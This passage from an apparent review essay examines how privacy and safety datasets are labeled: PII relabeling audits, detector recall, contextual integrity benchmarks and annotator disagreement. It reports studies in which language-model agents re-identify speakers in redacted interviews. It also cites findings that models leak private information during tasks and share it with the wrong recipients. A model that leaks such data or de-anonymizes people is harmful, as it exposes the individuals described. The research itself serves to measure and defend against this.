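To find out how common such cases were, Hsu and Berlin searched the texts for words that name the category, such as "passport", in all eight of the dataset's languages. These words appeared in 54.2 percent of the texts that were positive under both label sets, but in 0.24 percent of those that were positive only under the original labels. Looser hints, such as "ID" or "payment", appeared in 80.4 and 27.5 percent of the two groups, respectively.

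This is strong evidence that GPT-5 Mini followed the instruction to require context. It doesn't show that the instruction is right, because the same pattern would appear whether or not the removed strings deserved protection. But the new labels don't depend on category names alone, since almost half of the shared positives contain no category name. For example, one is a German request for a 16-digit number "to pay your diploma fees", where the purpose makes a credit card number likely.

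On Nemotron-PII, the original and new labels mostly agreed. The main change was that more texts were labeled as containing an IP address. Of the texts with this label in either set, 29 percent had it only in the new set. In nearly all of these, the IP address was part of a web link that was originally labeled only as a link.

### What the audit checked

Hsu and Berlin then had two other models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, judge samples of the disagreements. For each of the five AI4Privacy categories, the sample was 50 positives that the relabeling had removed. GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with the new labels in 68 percent of these cases on average, and Claude Opus 5 in 72 percent. For the IP addresses that the relabeling had added, the figures were 100 and 98 percent.

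With an agreement rate of about 70 percent, the new labels can still omit many correct positives. Suppose the original labels mark 100 texts as passport positives and the relabeling keeps 30. If the judges are right that 30 percent of the other 70 should have stayed, the new labels have wrongly dropped 21 texts and contain only 30 of the 51 correct positives, or 59 percent.

The researchers reviewed the cases where both judges agreed with the original labels. Most were inconclusive or depended on a national format. One text includes a request for "your 756.0754.6599.08", which matches the pattern of a Swiss social security number. A Swiss reader might recognize it at once. Even though the evidence is in the text, the label depends on whether the labeler knows the format. Hsu and Berlin say they could improve the constitutions to cover such formats.

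The audit also has a limit that more samples wouldn't remove. The judges decided whether the context supported the category, which is the criterion the constitutions already use. They could catch GPT-5 Mini's mistakes in applying the definition but did not consider whether someone would be worse off if the string became public.

### How the scores changed

The researchers trained a small Cisco detector on the new labels and compared it with Privacy Filter and two GLiNER detectors, one by NVIDIA and one by Fastino. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a category in at most 0.1 percent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on the two benchmarks. The Cisco detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original labels.

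The table gives recall in percent for the five disputed AI4Privacy categories and for IP addresses in Nemotron-PII. The detectors' outputs are the same under both sets of labels.

| Category | Cisco, new labels | Cisco, original labels | Best rival, new labels | Best rival, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 97.6 | 95.5 | 68.5 | 57.3 |
| Driver's license | 90.9 | 30.6 | 72.3 | 18.5 |
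| Passport | 96.7 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 19.7 |
| Social security | 92.3 | 23.7 | 49.4 | 12.6 |
| Tax number | 85.4 | 39.4 | 63.7 | 24.3 |
| IP address | 98.6 | 99.9 | 72.1 | 99.5 |

The Cisco detector finds either nearly all social security numbers or only a quarter of them, depending on which labels are used. For IP addresses, its lead over the best rival is 27 percentage points under the new labels and less than one point under the original ones. That rival, NVIDIA's detector, was trained on Nemotron-PII's training data, and Hsu and Berlin suggest that it learned to skip IP addresses inside links because the dataset leaves them unlabeled.

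The detector's lead under the original labels is good evidence that its advantage doesn't come only from sharing a rubric with the test. But the comparison isn't fully independent, because the chatbot conversations had no labels and Hsu and Berlin used their own constitutions to decide which flags were false. If a rival flagged unexplained codes, they would have counted those flags as errors and given it a stricter threshold, which would lower its recall under either set of labels. When they counted every flag in the conversations as false and allowed a looser limit of 0.5 percent, their detector still led in 12 comparisons under the new labels and 9 under the original ones.

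The credit card figures also suggest that the detector didn't fully learn the rule about context. The new labels removed at least 59 percent of the original credit card positives, yet the detector flagged 95.5 percent of all the original ones, so it must have flagged more than nine in ten of those removed. These flags are mistakes under the detector's own rubric, but they don't lower recall.

The researchers also ran a separate test of exact spans, which does penalize false flags. They chose new thresholds for it and scored everything against the new labels. On AI4Privacy, the Cisco detector had a higher F1 than NVIDIA's (0.865 to 0.791) but a lower one than Fastino's (0.816 to 0.851). On Nemotron-PII, it won all three comparisons.

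### Privacy Filter and the author-only rule

A stricter rule about whose information counts can change scores even more. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) presents a synthetic dataset of 4,491 medical consultations and 4,197 legal questions. It first defines PII broadly as information that can identify, contact or locate a specific individual and that should stay private for security reasons. For the dataset, it narrows this to information about the person who wrote the text.

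A language model wrote each text with placeholders for the author's details, and a program replaced these with fake values. The model then added names, numbers and addresses unrelated to the author, which count as non-PII. In one legal question, the author's name is PII, but an attorney's name and office address are not. Savkin and colleagues acknowledge that information about people close to the author could also be PII and that their dataset doesn't cover it. The generation instructions aren't entirely consistent with limiting PII to the author's own details, since they describe the author's phone number as one associated with "the author or his relatives".

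When OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on SPY without further training, precision was 0.414, recall 0.795 and F1 0.545. According to OpenAI, precision is lower because SPY labels only the author's details while Privacy Filter also masks other people's, and recall is lower because Privacy Filter fails to recognize unusual account numbers.

At these scores, Privacy Filter finds 795 of every 1,000 tokens that SPY labels as PII, misses 205 and flags about 1,125 others. Eliminating the false flags at the same recall would raise F1 to 0.89, while finding every labeled token at the same precision would raise it to only 0.59. The unfamiliar account numbers can therefore explain only a small part of the low score.

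A separate evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), supports this. It reports F1 for each type of identifier, counting only exact span matches. On SPY's medical texts, Privacy Filter scored 0.672 for account numbers, its highest score for any type. It scored 0.504 for email addresses, compared with 0.969 on an AI4Privacy benchmark. Email addresses look much the same in both datasets, so the drop probably has more to do with whose addresses each dataset labels.

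The author-only rule may not account for all the false flags. Uppala also asked GPT-4o for all PII in the medical texts, without mentioning authors. GPT-4o's recall of 0.949 and F1 of 0.702 imply a precision of about 0.56, against 0.32 for Privacy Filter. Some of Privacy Filter's extra flags may therefore be errors even under its own definitions, such as flags on a clinic's public phone number. Separating the difference in definition from ordinary mistakes would require counting how many flagged items belong to private people and how many to organizations, which nobody has done.

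After OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on 10 percent of SPY's training data, F1 rose to 0.962. The improvement shows that the model can adapt to a new rubric with little data, but it is doubtful that the model protects privacy better. To score well, it has to leave a patient's sister's phone number unmasked if SPY treats the number as unrelated to the author, although HIPAA's list of identifiers would include it in a medical record.

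Lee applied a SPY-style procedure to Korean documents, such as contracts and financial records, to test how people judge this kind of label. Four annotators who didn't see the labels agreed with only 26 percent of the sampled "keep" labels, compared with 88 percent of those from Lee's own method, which considers each identifier's relations to the people and organizations in the document. Lee counted "uncertain" judgments as disagreement. These made up about two fifths of the judgments on the SPY-style labels, so the annotators rejected about a third outright.

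The rule probably works worse for contracts than for the medical and legal questions Savkin and colleagues designed it for, because a contract usually involves several people. Lee also found that a classifier could predict most of the SPY-style labels from an identifier's value and type alone. If the original dataset has the same weakness, part of Privacy Filter's improvement may come from patterns in the generated values rather than from identifying the author.

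### Type and exposure

Whether a string is a passport number is a different question from whether it exposes someone, and a label that is correct for one question can be wrong for the other.

| Text | Does it contain a listed type of identifier? | Does it expose someone? |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" | Unclear | Yes, to anyone who can look up the code |
| A web link containing 192.168.1.100 | Yes, an IP address | Not by the IP address alone |
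| A company's switchboard number | Yes, a phone number | No |
| An employee's payroll account | Yes, an account number | Yes |
| "The only dentist in our village is in treatment for alcoholism" | No | Yes, to the neighbors |

If a label should reflect what the text supports, Hsu and Berlin were right to remove the first text from the "passport number" category. But a filter that relies on the new labels may leave the code in a log, where an airline or border agency with matching records could still use it. That risk to the code's owner depends little on whether a reader could have guessed the code's type.

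The second text comes from Nemotron-PII and is one of the cases the relabeling added. Its IP address, 192.168.1.100, is in a range reserved for private networks. Many homes and offices use the same address, so it can't single out a person without further information about the network. The two judges' near-perfect agreement on the added IP addresses therefore shows only that they agreed on the type of data, not that the addresses identify anyone.

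Which label set better represents privacy depends on the use. Someone who wants to remove every possible identifier before sharing a file may prefer the original AI4Privacy labels, which tend to mark a suspicious code for masking even when its type is unclear. However, a detector trained on them may learn to mask harmless order numbers. The new labels suit a company that handles each type of identifier differently, for example by blocking tax numbers but only monitoring phone numbers. Neither set records whose information a string is or who could use it.

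Hsu and Berlin deliberately leave later software to assess sensitivity, which is reasonable. A labeler can often check an identifier's type from the text, but whether it exposes someone depends on facts outside the text. An organization can also change its policy on business numbers without retraining the detector. But the later software can assess only what the detector passes on, so this approach fails for codes whose type is unclear and for sentences that expose someone without using an identifier.

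Annotators can record more of the factors that determine exposure. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026), annotators list what a text reveals about each person separately, and rate how hard it is to infer and how certain they are. Such a label would keep the patient's details separate from the sister's, though it takes far more work than marking a phone number.

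## Privacy that identifier labels miss

A labeler who marks identifiers would mark nothing in the sentence about the village dentist, although neighbors could use it to identify a patient. Two accounts of privacy cover such cases. In the first, people lose privacy when someone can single them out or infer a sensitive fact about them. In the second, called contextual integrity, they lose it when information about them flows in a way that breaks the norms of its setting.

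### Identifying someone without a name

Suppose software removes every name and number from a health forum post and leaves this: "I teach chemistry at the secondary school in the town below the dam. Since my Parkinson's diagnosis, I've stopped doing demonstrations." The town, the job and the illness each fit many people. But if the school has three chemistry teachers, the town and the job narrow the possible writers to three, and the illness probably narrows them to one.

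Researchers call such facts quasi-identifiers, because they identify someone only in combination. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, cite estimates that gender, date of birth and postal code together single out 63 to 87 percent of the US population. They also point out that a reader can learn a sensitive fact without working out who wrote what. If all three teachers had posted about having Parkinson's, anyone who knew this would know each teacher's diagnosis.

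To turn this account into a label, researchers need a cut-off. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymization software, has a language model infer personal attributes from the anonymized text. The re-identification risk is 1 if the model recovers a direct identifier, such as a name. Otherwise, it is the estimated chance of identifying the person from the other facts the model recovers. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which extends the test to Malaysia, counts a person as re-identified if the risk exceeds 0.2. Anyone not counted should therefore share their description with at least four other people.

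In the simplest case, the risk is one divided by the number of people who fit the description. The three chemistry teachers would each have a risk of 0.33, so the job and town would be enough for re-identification even without the illness. Ten nurses at a clinic would each have a risk of 0.1 and count as protected. *RAT-Bench* describes its threshold as fairly lenient and cites guidance from the UN's humanitarian office that sets acceptable risk at 0.05 or lower. The nurses' risk would exceed that limit.

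### Asking annotators what would identify someone

The Text Anonymization Benchmark was an early attempt to label text in this way. Twelve law students annotated 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, each with a named person to protect. They marked all personal information and then decided which of it a motivated outsider could know and use to identify that person. An outsider might know where someone lives or when they went into hospital, but probably not the exact time of a trip to the grocery store.

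The students marked 155,006 mentions of personal information. They labeled 4.4 percent as direct identifiers and 63.4 percent as quasi-identifiers, and left the rest visible. One case concerned a doctor who lost a job as a microbiologist and laboratory director in Derby. The annotator hid the doctor's name, birth year, employer, profession, laboratory and town. Privacy Filter's eight categories would cover the name and the birth year but not the profession.

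Pilán and colleagues also changed how they calculate recall. If a name appears four times and the software masks three of the mentions, ordinary recall is 75 percent, but readers can still see the name. Their benchmark therefore counts a name or fact as protected only if the software masks every mention. They also report recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, because missing a full name does more damage than missing a nationality.

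*LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) applies similar reasoning to scanned pages of business documents, which contain about nine critical identifiers each. If software has a 95 percent chance of catching each identifier, independently of the others, it will fully mask only 63 percent of pages with nine. In the paper's tests, a tool for inspecting the page raised GPT-5.5's F1 for locating identifiers from 0.09 to 0.25, but 96.8 percent of pages still leaked at least one critical identifier. That figure somewhat overstates exposure, because an identifier counts as leaked even if the model finds it but gives it the wrong type.

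The law students made the same masking decision for 67 percent of spans, with a kappa of 0.46. Some of this disagreement is legitimate. In the chemistry teacher's post, hiding either the job or the town might be enough, so two annotators could protect the author equally well by hiding different words. The benchmark keeps every annotator's choices instead of merging them into one answer.

These labels record what annotators expected an outsider to find out, and in 2022 the annotators did not have to consider language models that search the web. The labels are also meant to protect only one person per document. Masking everything about the applicant in a court case can leave a witness exposed, so *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* measures how well each person is protected against inference. Its dataset covers 1,712 people in 675 documents, which include some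 of the same court judgments as well as online posts.

### Attacking redacted text

A more direct test is to attack a redacted text and measure what the attacker learns. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah et al., 2025) does this with patient descriptions from medical exam questions and with real chatbot conversations. The attacker knows three facts from a person's record, reworded so that exact phrases rarely match, and searches the redacted records for the best fit. A language model then scores how much of the information in the person's original record is revealed by the record the attacker found.

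Microsoft's Azure tool for removing PII deleted direct identifiers from the medical records, but the attacker still found the right record 79 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for unredacted records. By this measure, 74 percent of the information remained available, for a privacy score of 0.26 out of 1. A conventional measure based on shared wording gave the tool 0.73, but it gave unredacted records 0.71, so almost none of that apparent protection came from the tool.

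The 74 percent figure is easy to overinterpret. The patients are fictional, the attacker starts with facts from the record itself, and even untouched records scored 85 percent instead of 100. Much of the remaining information was the medical detail that makes such records useful. A language model answered 67 percent of the exam questions correctly with the redacted descriptions and 44 percent without any description. The 79 percent figure is more informative because it means that someone who knows a little about a patient can usually find that patient's record after the identifiers are removed.

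Language models that search the web don't need anyone to supply the three facts. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about themselves. They removed all personal names, asked language models to identify each speaker, and checked every guess against the person's known identity. The five best configurations named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews, even though the texts would have scored almost perfectly on a test of name removal.

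Wen and Li then tried several protections on 143 interviews that at least one attacker had solved. The table gives the average success rate of twelve attackers.

| Treatment | Characters changed (%) | Speakers identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0 | 75.1 |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42 | 62.0 |
| Presidio masks, then a model paraphrases | 1.50 | 45.9 |
| A model redacts phrases like those attackers used | 2.64 | 35.1 |
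| A model replaces true details with false ones | 0.85 | 34.2 |

Presidio, Microsoft's open-source PII detector, masked little because the speakers could be identified from ordinary phrasing, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a time span. After Presidio had run, the most successful attacker, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3 percent of the speakers. This is not an estimate for people in general, because everyone in the study had a public profile and the 143 interviews exclude those whose speakers no attacker identified.

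Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, attacked 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymized form and found verifiable evidence of the speaker's identity in 53, or about 4 percent. After Presidio masked identifiers in those 53, attackers could still identify between 26 and 40 speakers, depending on the attacking model. When a language model instead rewrote the details that an attacker might search for, the number fell to between 0 and 7. Most people in such a dataset may therefore be safe, but masking more identifiers does fairly little to protect the rest.

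Agents can also combine weak clues in data other than interviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on film ratings from the Netflix Prize, a well-known case of failed anonymization. In the setting with the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2 percent of identities, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

Attacks can supply training labels as well as scores. For the fourth treatment in the table, Wen and Li had a language model read the attackers' searches and mark the phrases in each interview that had revealed the speaker's identity. They trained a smaller model on these labels, and it found 52 percent of the marked text in new interviews. These labels have an advantage over a list of identifier types because they are based on what attackers used.

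The weakness of re-identification labels is that they depend on the attacker. On the same 143 interviews, before any further protection, GPT-4.1 Mini without web search identified 11.2 percent of speakers and Kimi K3 identified 97.2 percent. A phrase that today's models can't use may identify someone next year, when models are better or a new web page appears. The labels also miss harm to bystanders. An attacker that finds the right name but chooses someone else often links the interview to a specific stranger, and a "not re-identified" label would count this as successful privacy protection.

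### Contextual integrity

The chemistry teacher can tell a neurologist everything in the post, with a full name attached, without losing any privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and describes each flow by five parameters:

- the sender
- the subject, whom the information is about
- the recipient
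- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information passes on, such as confidentiality or consent

Changing one parameter can change whether a flow is appropriate. In every row of the table, the subject is the teacher and the information is the diagnosis. The last column gives the answer most people would probably expect.

| Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle | Appropriate? |
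|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Neurologist | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Teacher | Head of the school | To arrange lighter duties | Yes |
| Neurologist | Head of the school | Without the teacher's consent | No |
| Forum | Insurance company | For payment | No |

A label on the word "Parkinson's" can't distinguish these flows, because the word is the same in all four. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) similarly argues that redaction software can't be said to preserve privacy, because it lacks the context needed to decide whether a passage is private. *RedactionBench* (2026) also criticizes three widely used PII datasets, including AI4Privacy's and Nemotron-PII, for each defining its own list of categories instead of a notion of privacy.

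Contextual integrity also allows people to challenge existing norms. If a new practice breaks a norm, they can ask who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of its setting. A hospital that starts sharing scans with a research program may go against patients' expectations and still be justified. A full label under this theory would therefore require a description of the information flow, the relevant norm and sometimes an ethical argument about that norm.

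### Eight raters and 714 pairs

Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, collected labels for an AI assistant that fills in web forms. They listed 51 types of information, from shoe size to criminal history, and 14 kinds of form, such as a credit card application and a restaurant newsletter. For all 714 pairs, eight raters judged whether the information was relevant to the form and whether it was necessary for the form's purpose. For example, a birthday is relevant to a loyalty program, which might send a voucher, but it isn't necessary.

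To measure social norms instead of personal preferences, the researchers asked raters to predict what other people think. A rating of 5 for necessity meant almost all US citizens would call the information necessary, 3 meant they would probably be split, and 1 meant almost all would disagree. Under a "no veto" rule, a pair became "necessary" if nobody rated it below 3 and "not necessary" if nobody rated it above 3. Seven ratings of 5 and one of 2 would produce the label "unsure".

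| How the labels for necessity were combined | Necessary | Not necessary | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight raters chose 5, or all chose 1 | 16 | 340 | 386 |
| No veto | 50 | 460 | 232 |
| No veto, with existing rules replacing ratings | 87 | 470 | 185 |

The published counts add up to 742 instead of 714, so they are only approximate. They still show how much the labels depend on the rule for combining them.

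Ghalebikesabi and colleagues attribute the raters' disagreements to a mixture of norms and personal expectations. Raters mostly agreed that pregnancy and sexual orientation are very private, but they disagreed about credit history, which people in some cultures consider more sensitive than others do. One rater answered that a US credit card application doesn't require a social security number. This contradicts common practice but is technically correct, because non-citizens can use other identification. Raters drew on their own knowledge and habits even though they were instructed to predict public opinion.

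Where a law or regulation determined the answer, the researchers used it instead of the ratings. For example, US rules require a tax number for a cash purchase of more than $10,000, so the label for that pair is "necessary" whatever the raters thought. The rule doesn't cover another form in the study, which is for an $8,000 purchase. Laws and regulations supplied 59 "necessary" labels and 38 "not necessary" ones. They reduced the number of unsure pairs by 47, mostly matched by an increase in "necessary" labels.

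The assistant's score depended heavily on the choice of labels. Judged by the combined labels, a version that reasoned in terms of contextual integrity filled in about 1 percent of the fields it should have left blank. In a smaller test on 14 forms, such an assistant filled in 17 percent of these fields when the researchers scored it against the rater who considered the least information necessary. Part of the gap probably arises because the combined labels set disputed fields aside as "unsure".

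Information can also be appropriate to share without being necessary. A guest's nut allergy isn't necessary for booking a restaurant table, but most people would find it appropriate to mention. The evaluation counts unnecessary sharing as a leak, so it measures whether an assistant shares as little as possible, which is only part of contextual integrity.

### Are laws and ratings norms?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, make this criticism of the field. They reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, including the study with eight raters. Seven specified all five parameters of an information flow, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow rather than as something else, such as secrecy or minimal sharing. None used actual privacy norms or examined whether the norms were legitimate.

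In their view, researchers have used laws and survey answers as substitutes for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Survey respondents can object to a flow of information that serves a legitimate purpose. For example, US doctors have to report certain diseases to the authorities, and some patients may consider this a breach of confidence even though it protects public health. A majority can also approve of a practice that treats a minority badly.

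Researchers can reply that a benchmark needs answers it can score, and that experts can't debate each of 714 pairs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe identifying norms as an unsolved research problem and use laws only where they find one that applies. A legal requirement is also good evidence about some flows, since an assistant that withholds a mandatory tax number can't complete the purchase. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes another benchmark, PrivaCI-Bench, that takes its cases from real court decisions, so anyone can see whose authority each label rests on.

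These replies justify the labels for a narrower purpose than their name suggests. Court rulings can support a claim that a model recognizes violations of the law, and ratings can support a claim about what a small group believes most Americans think. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept such uses and say the earlier work isn't obsolete. They object when researchers then claim to have measured privacy as contextual integrity defines it. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) takes up their argument and calls the theory "a distant ideal" for practical systems, because fixed rules from laws, crowds or researchers don't adapt when norms change.

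Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object that none of the studies accounted for how rewording a prompt can change a model's answers. The objection is only partly fair to Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who compared their assistants' decisions across reworded versions of the same form. The decisions of their assistant based on contextual integrity varied less than those of the others.

### Whether models judge privacy as people do

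Developers could use language models to label far more text if the models judged privacy as people do. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) surveyed 677 people around the world and compared their views of privacy in text with those of 13 language models. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) uses that study's human ratings of 250 texts. It uses alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, to measure agreement.

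| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 and the average human rating | 0.716 |
| Small model trained to imitate it, and the average human rating | 0.737 |
| Small model and individual people | 0.514 |
| Individual people with one another | 0.54 |

The small model's ratings agree with individuals' ratings about as well as those individuals' ratings agree with one another. Its higher agreement with the average rating doesn't make it a better judge than a person, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each rater. The result supports using the model to estimate how sensitive a typical person would find a text. The model can't replace the judgment of a particular person, such as someone who has already lost a job because of an illness.

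Sensitivity is also a different construct from the two accounts of privacy. A rater who sees only the chemistry teacher's post can judge that the diagnosis is sensitive, but not whether the recipient should have it. The rater may also miss that the job and the town identify the author, and a model that matched human ratings perfectly would then miss it too.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compared models with people on judgments that do specify a recipient and a purpose. Google's Gemini Ultra tended to be less certain about the pairs the raters disagreed on. The smaller Gemini Pro showed this pattern only when the researchers asked it to reason in terms of contextual integrity. This is encouraging for labeling, because a model's uncertainty can then be used to send disputed cases to a person.

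A model's actions may not match its stated judgment. According to *IDP-Bench* (2026), the earlier benchmark PrivacyLens found that models often behave differently when carrying out a task than when answering direct questions about privacy, and that leading models leaked private information in more than 25 percent of interactions. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), four models played people who held information such as a social security number or home address. They shared it in every conversation with the rightful recipient, but they also shared it in some conversations with the wrong person. They would have scored perfectly on a test with only rightful recipients.

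Scoring such behavior can have the same problem as identifier lists. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for checking whether phrases or attributes from a prepared list appear in a model's output. If the list for the chemistry teacher contains "Parkinson's", an assistant could tell the head of the school about "the tremor and the new medication" and still pass. *PrivacyAlign* argues for human annotations that include the reasons for each judgment, which would let a developer see whether an annotator objected to the information, the recipient or the lack of consent.

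## What annotator disagreement shows and how it becomes one label

Annotators may disagree about an item's label for different reasons, and the labels don't record those reasons. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that immigrants are ruining the country, and the chatbot replies, "Why do you think that?" Some annotators label the reply safe and others unsafe. The table gives five possible reasons for an "unsafe" label.

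| Cause | How it leads to "unsafe" | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator judged the user's message instead of the reply | Training and checks |
| Vague rubric | The rubric doesn't specify whether a chatbot must object to prejudice, so the annotator assumed that it must | A clearer rule |
| Ambiguous item | The earlier messages are missing, and the annotator guessed that the chatbot had been encouraging the user | More context |
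| Different values | The annotator believes that staying neutral about prejudice does harm | A decision about whose view the label represents |
| No settled opinion | The annotator had never thought about it and might answer "safe" tomorrow | Asking again, and giving unstable answers less weight |

Harvey and colleagues separate vague rubrics from ambiguous items because better instructions can't supply information that an item lacks. They also attribute some disagreement to the wrong kind of annotator, as when a language model completes a task meant to collect human preferences. Vague rubrics are harder to tell apart from differences in values, because clarifying a rubric can require siding with some annotators against others, as when deciding whether a chatbot must object to prejudice.

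Random mistakes mainly reduce reliability, because the same annotator would probably give a different label on a second reading. A mistake that many annotators share also affects validity. A vague rubric lowers both agreement and validity, because annotators apply their own definitions and one label then covers several concepts. An ambiguous item lowers agreement, and if annotators must answer yes or no, their guesses are recorded as judgments.

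People with different values can disagree even when each is consistent over time. Their disagreement raises a question of validity about whose judgment the label is supposed to represent. When people have no settled opinion, their answers are unreliable because they change when someone repeats the question, and invalid because there is no opinion to measure.

Managers who treat every disagreement as carelessness choose the wrong remedy when the cause is the rubric. Harvey and colleagues describe a study in which annotation managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and declining to pay them. If the rubric was vague, new annotators would have disagreed too.

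### Inferring the causes from the labels

The DICES dataset (Aroyo et al., 2023) made it possible to study annotator disagreement in detail. One part of it has 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who tried to provoke it, and 123 people rated each conversation. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) used these ratings to work out what each annotator was reacting to.

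They had a language model list the relevant features of each conversation, such as "the chatbot asks a follow-up question". For each annotator, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted that person's "unsafe" labels from these features. They then compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some annotators labeled conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot. Oesterling and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the task. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled the examples of both behaviors as safe, but Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to gaps in the policy, which didn't clearly cover either behavior.

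The method worked in a test with a known answer. Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules revealed the difference. Nobody knows human annotators' true reasons, so the rules fitted to their labels are only a plausible account. An annotator who flagged a conversation because of the user's words may have misread the instructions or thought a decent chatbot would have ended the conversation.

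The same method showed differences between groups of annotators. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age caused the difference.

### What explained the ratings in PluriHarms

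*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built around borderline cases. A language model wrote versions of 5,692 requests at eleven levels of harm, and an algorithm selected 150 of these, mostly from the middle of the range. Each of 100 annotators in the United States rated all 150 from 0 to 100 according to their own values. They also answered questions about their background, moral views and empathy.

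Features of the requests explained 27.3 percent of the variation in ratings. Requests connected with child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those connected with psychological or social harm got lower ones. This suggests that annotators gave more weight to immediate, physical dangers. Language models identified the features, so their mistakes would affect the result.

Annotators' traits explained 2.3 percent of the variation, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often tended to give higher ratings. More educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. Race and sexual orientation had no significant effect on their own, but both were associated with small differences in how strongly annotators reacted to child harm.

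Li and colleagues conclude that annotators' traits help explain systematic disagreement. The effects are detectable but small, so a developer who knew an annotator's age, politics and psychological scores would still know little about how that person would rate a particular request. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the requests, which limits how much any trait could explain.

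A person's own ratings were much more informative. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one annotator's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that annotator's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average. When it received the average ratings of all annotators instead, they were off by 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 points with no examples. Using the annotator's own ratings instead of the average therefore reduced the error by a little under a quarter.

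Part of this gain may come from how annotators use the rating scale rather than from their values. Someone who rates almost everything above 80 is easy to predict from past ratings, whatever their views on crime or self-harm.

### Ratings that change with the wording

Personalization assumes that people have stable opinions to learn. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test this assumption first. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on people's judgments of their answers.

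Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that, on many issues, many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question at different times. Converse called these answers non-attitudes. There is little to have an opinion about in a routine greeting, and one annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

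Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. An annotator in PRISM rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

PluriHarms found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person rated a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and its counterpart 0. Three pairs are too few to estimate how common such large differences are, but they show that some of the variation in PluriHarms comes from individual annotators rating inconsistently, which a model of a person's values should not try to reproduce.

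Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. The more consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so a developer who filters for consistency also gets a stricter dataset. The stricter labels are not necessarily better. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may select strict annotators whether or not they read more carefully.

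The explanation of disagreement can also depend on what counts as an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a 2026 paper on the statistics of human labeling, finds that ambiguity is the main item-level source of error when the standard is a shared consensus label. When the standard is each annotator's own assessment, disagreement mostly reflects stable tendencies of the annotators.

### Asking for a ruling or an opinion

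Some disagreement depends on what the developer asked annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one stated view instead of their own, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own judgment. A platform needs prescriptive labels to enforce its content policy, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

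Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. Under descriptive annotation, disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to find. It may also come from mistakes, which are harder to spot because the researcher has no stated answer to compare the labels with.

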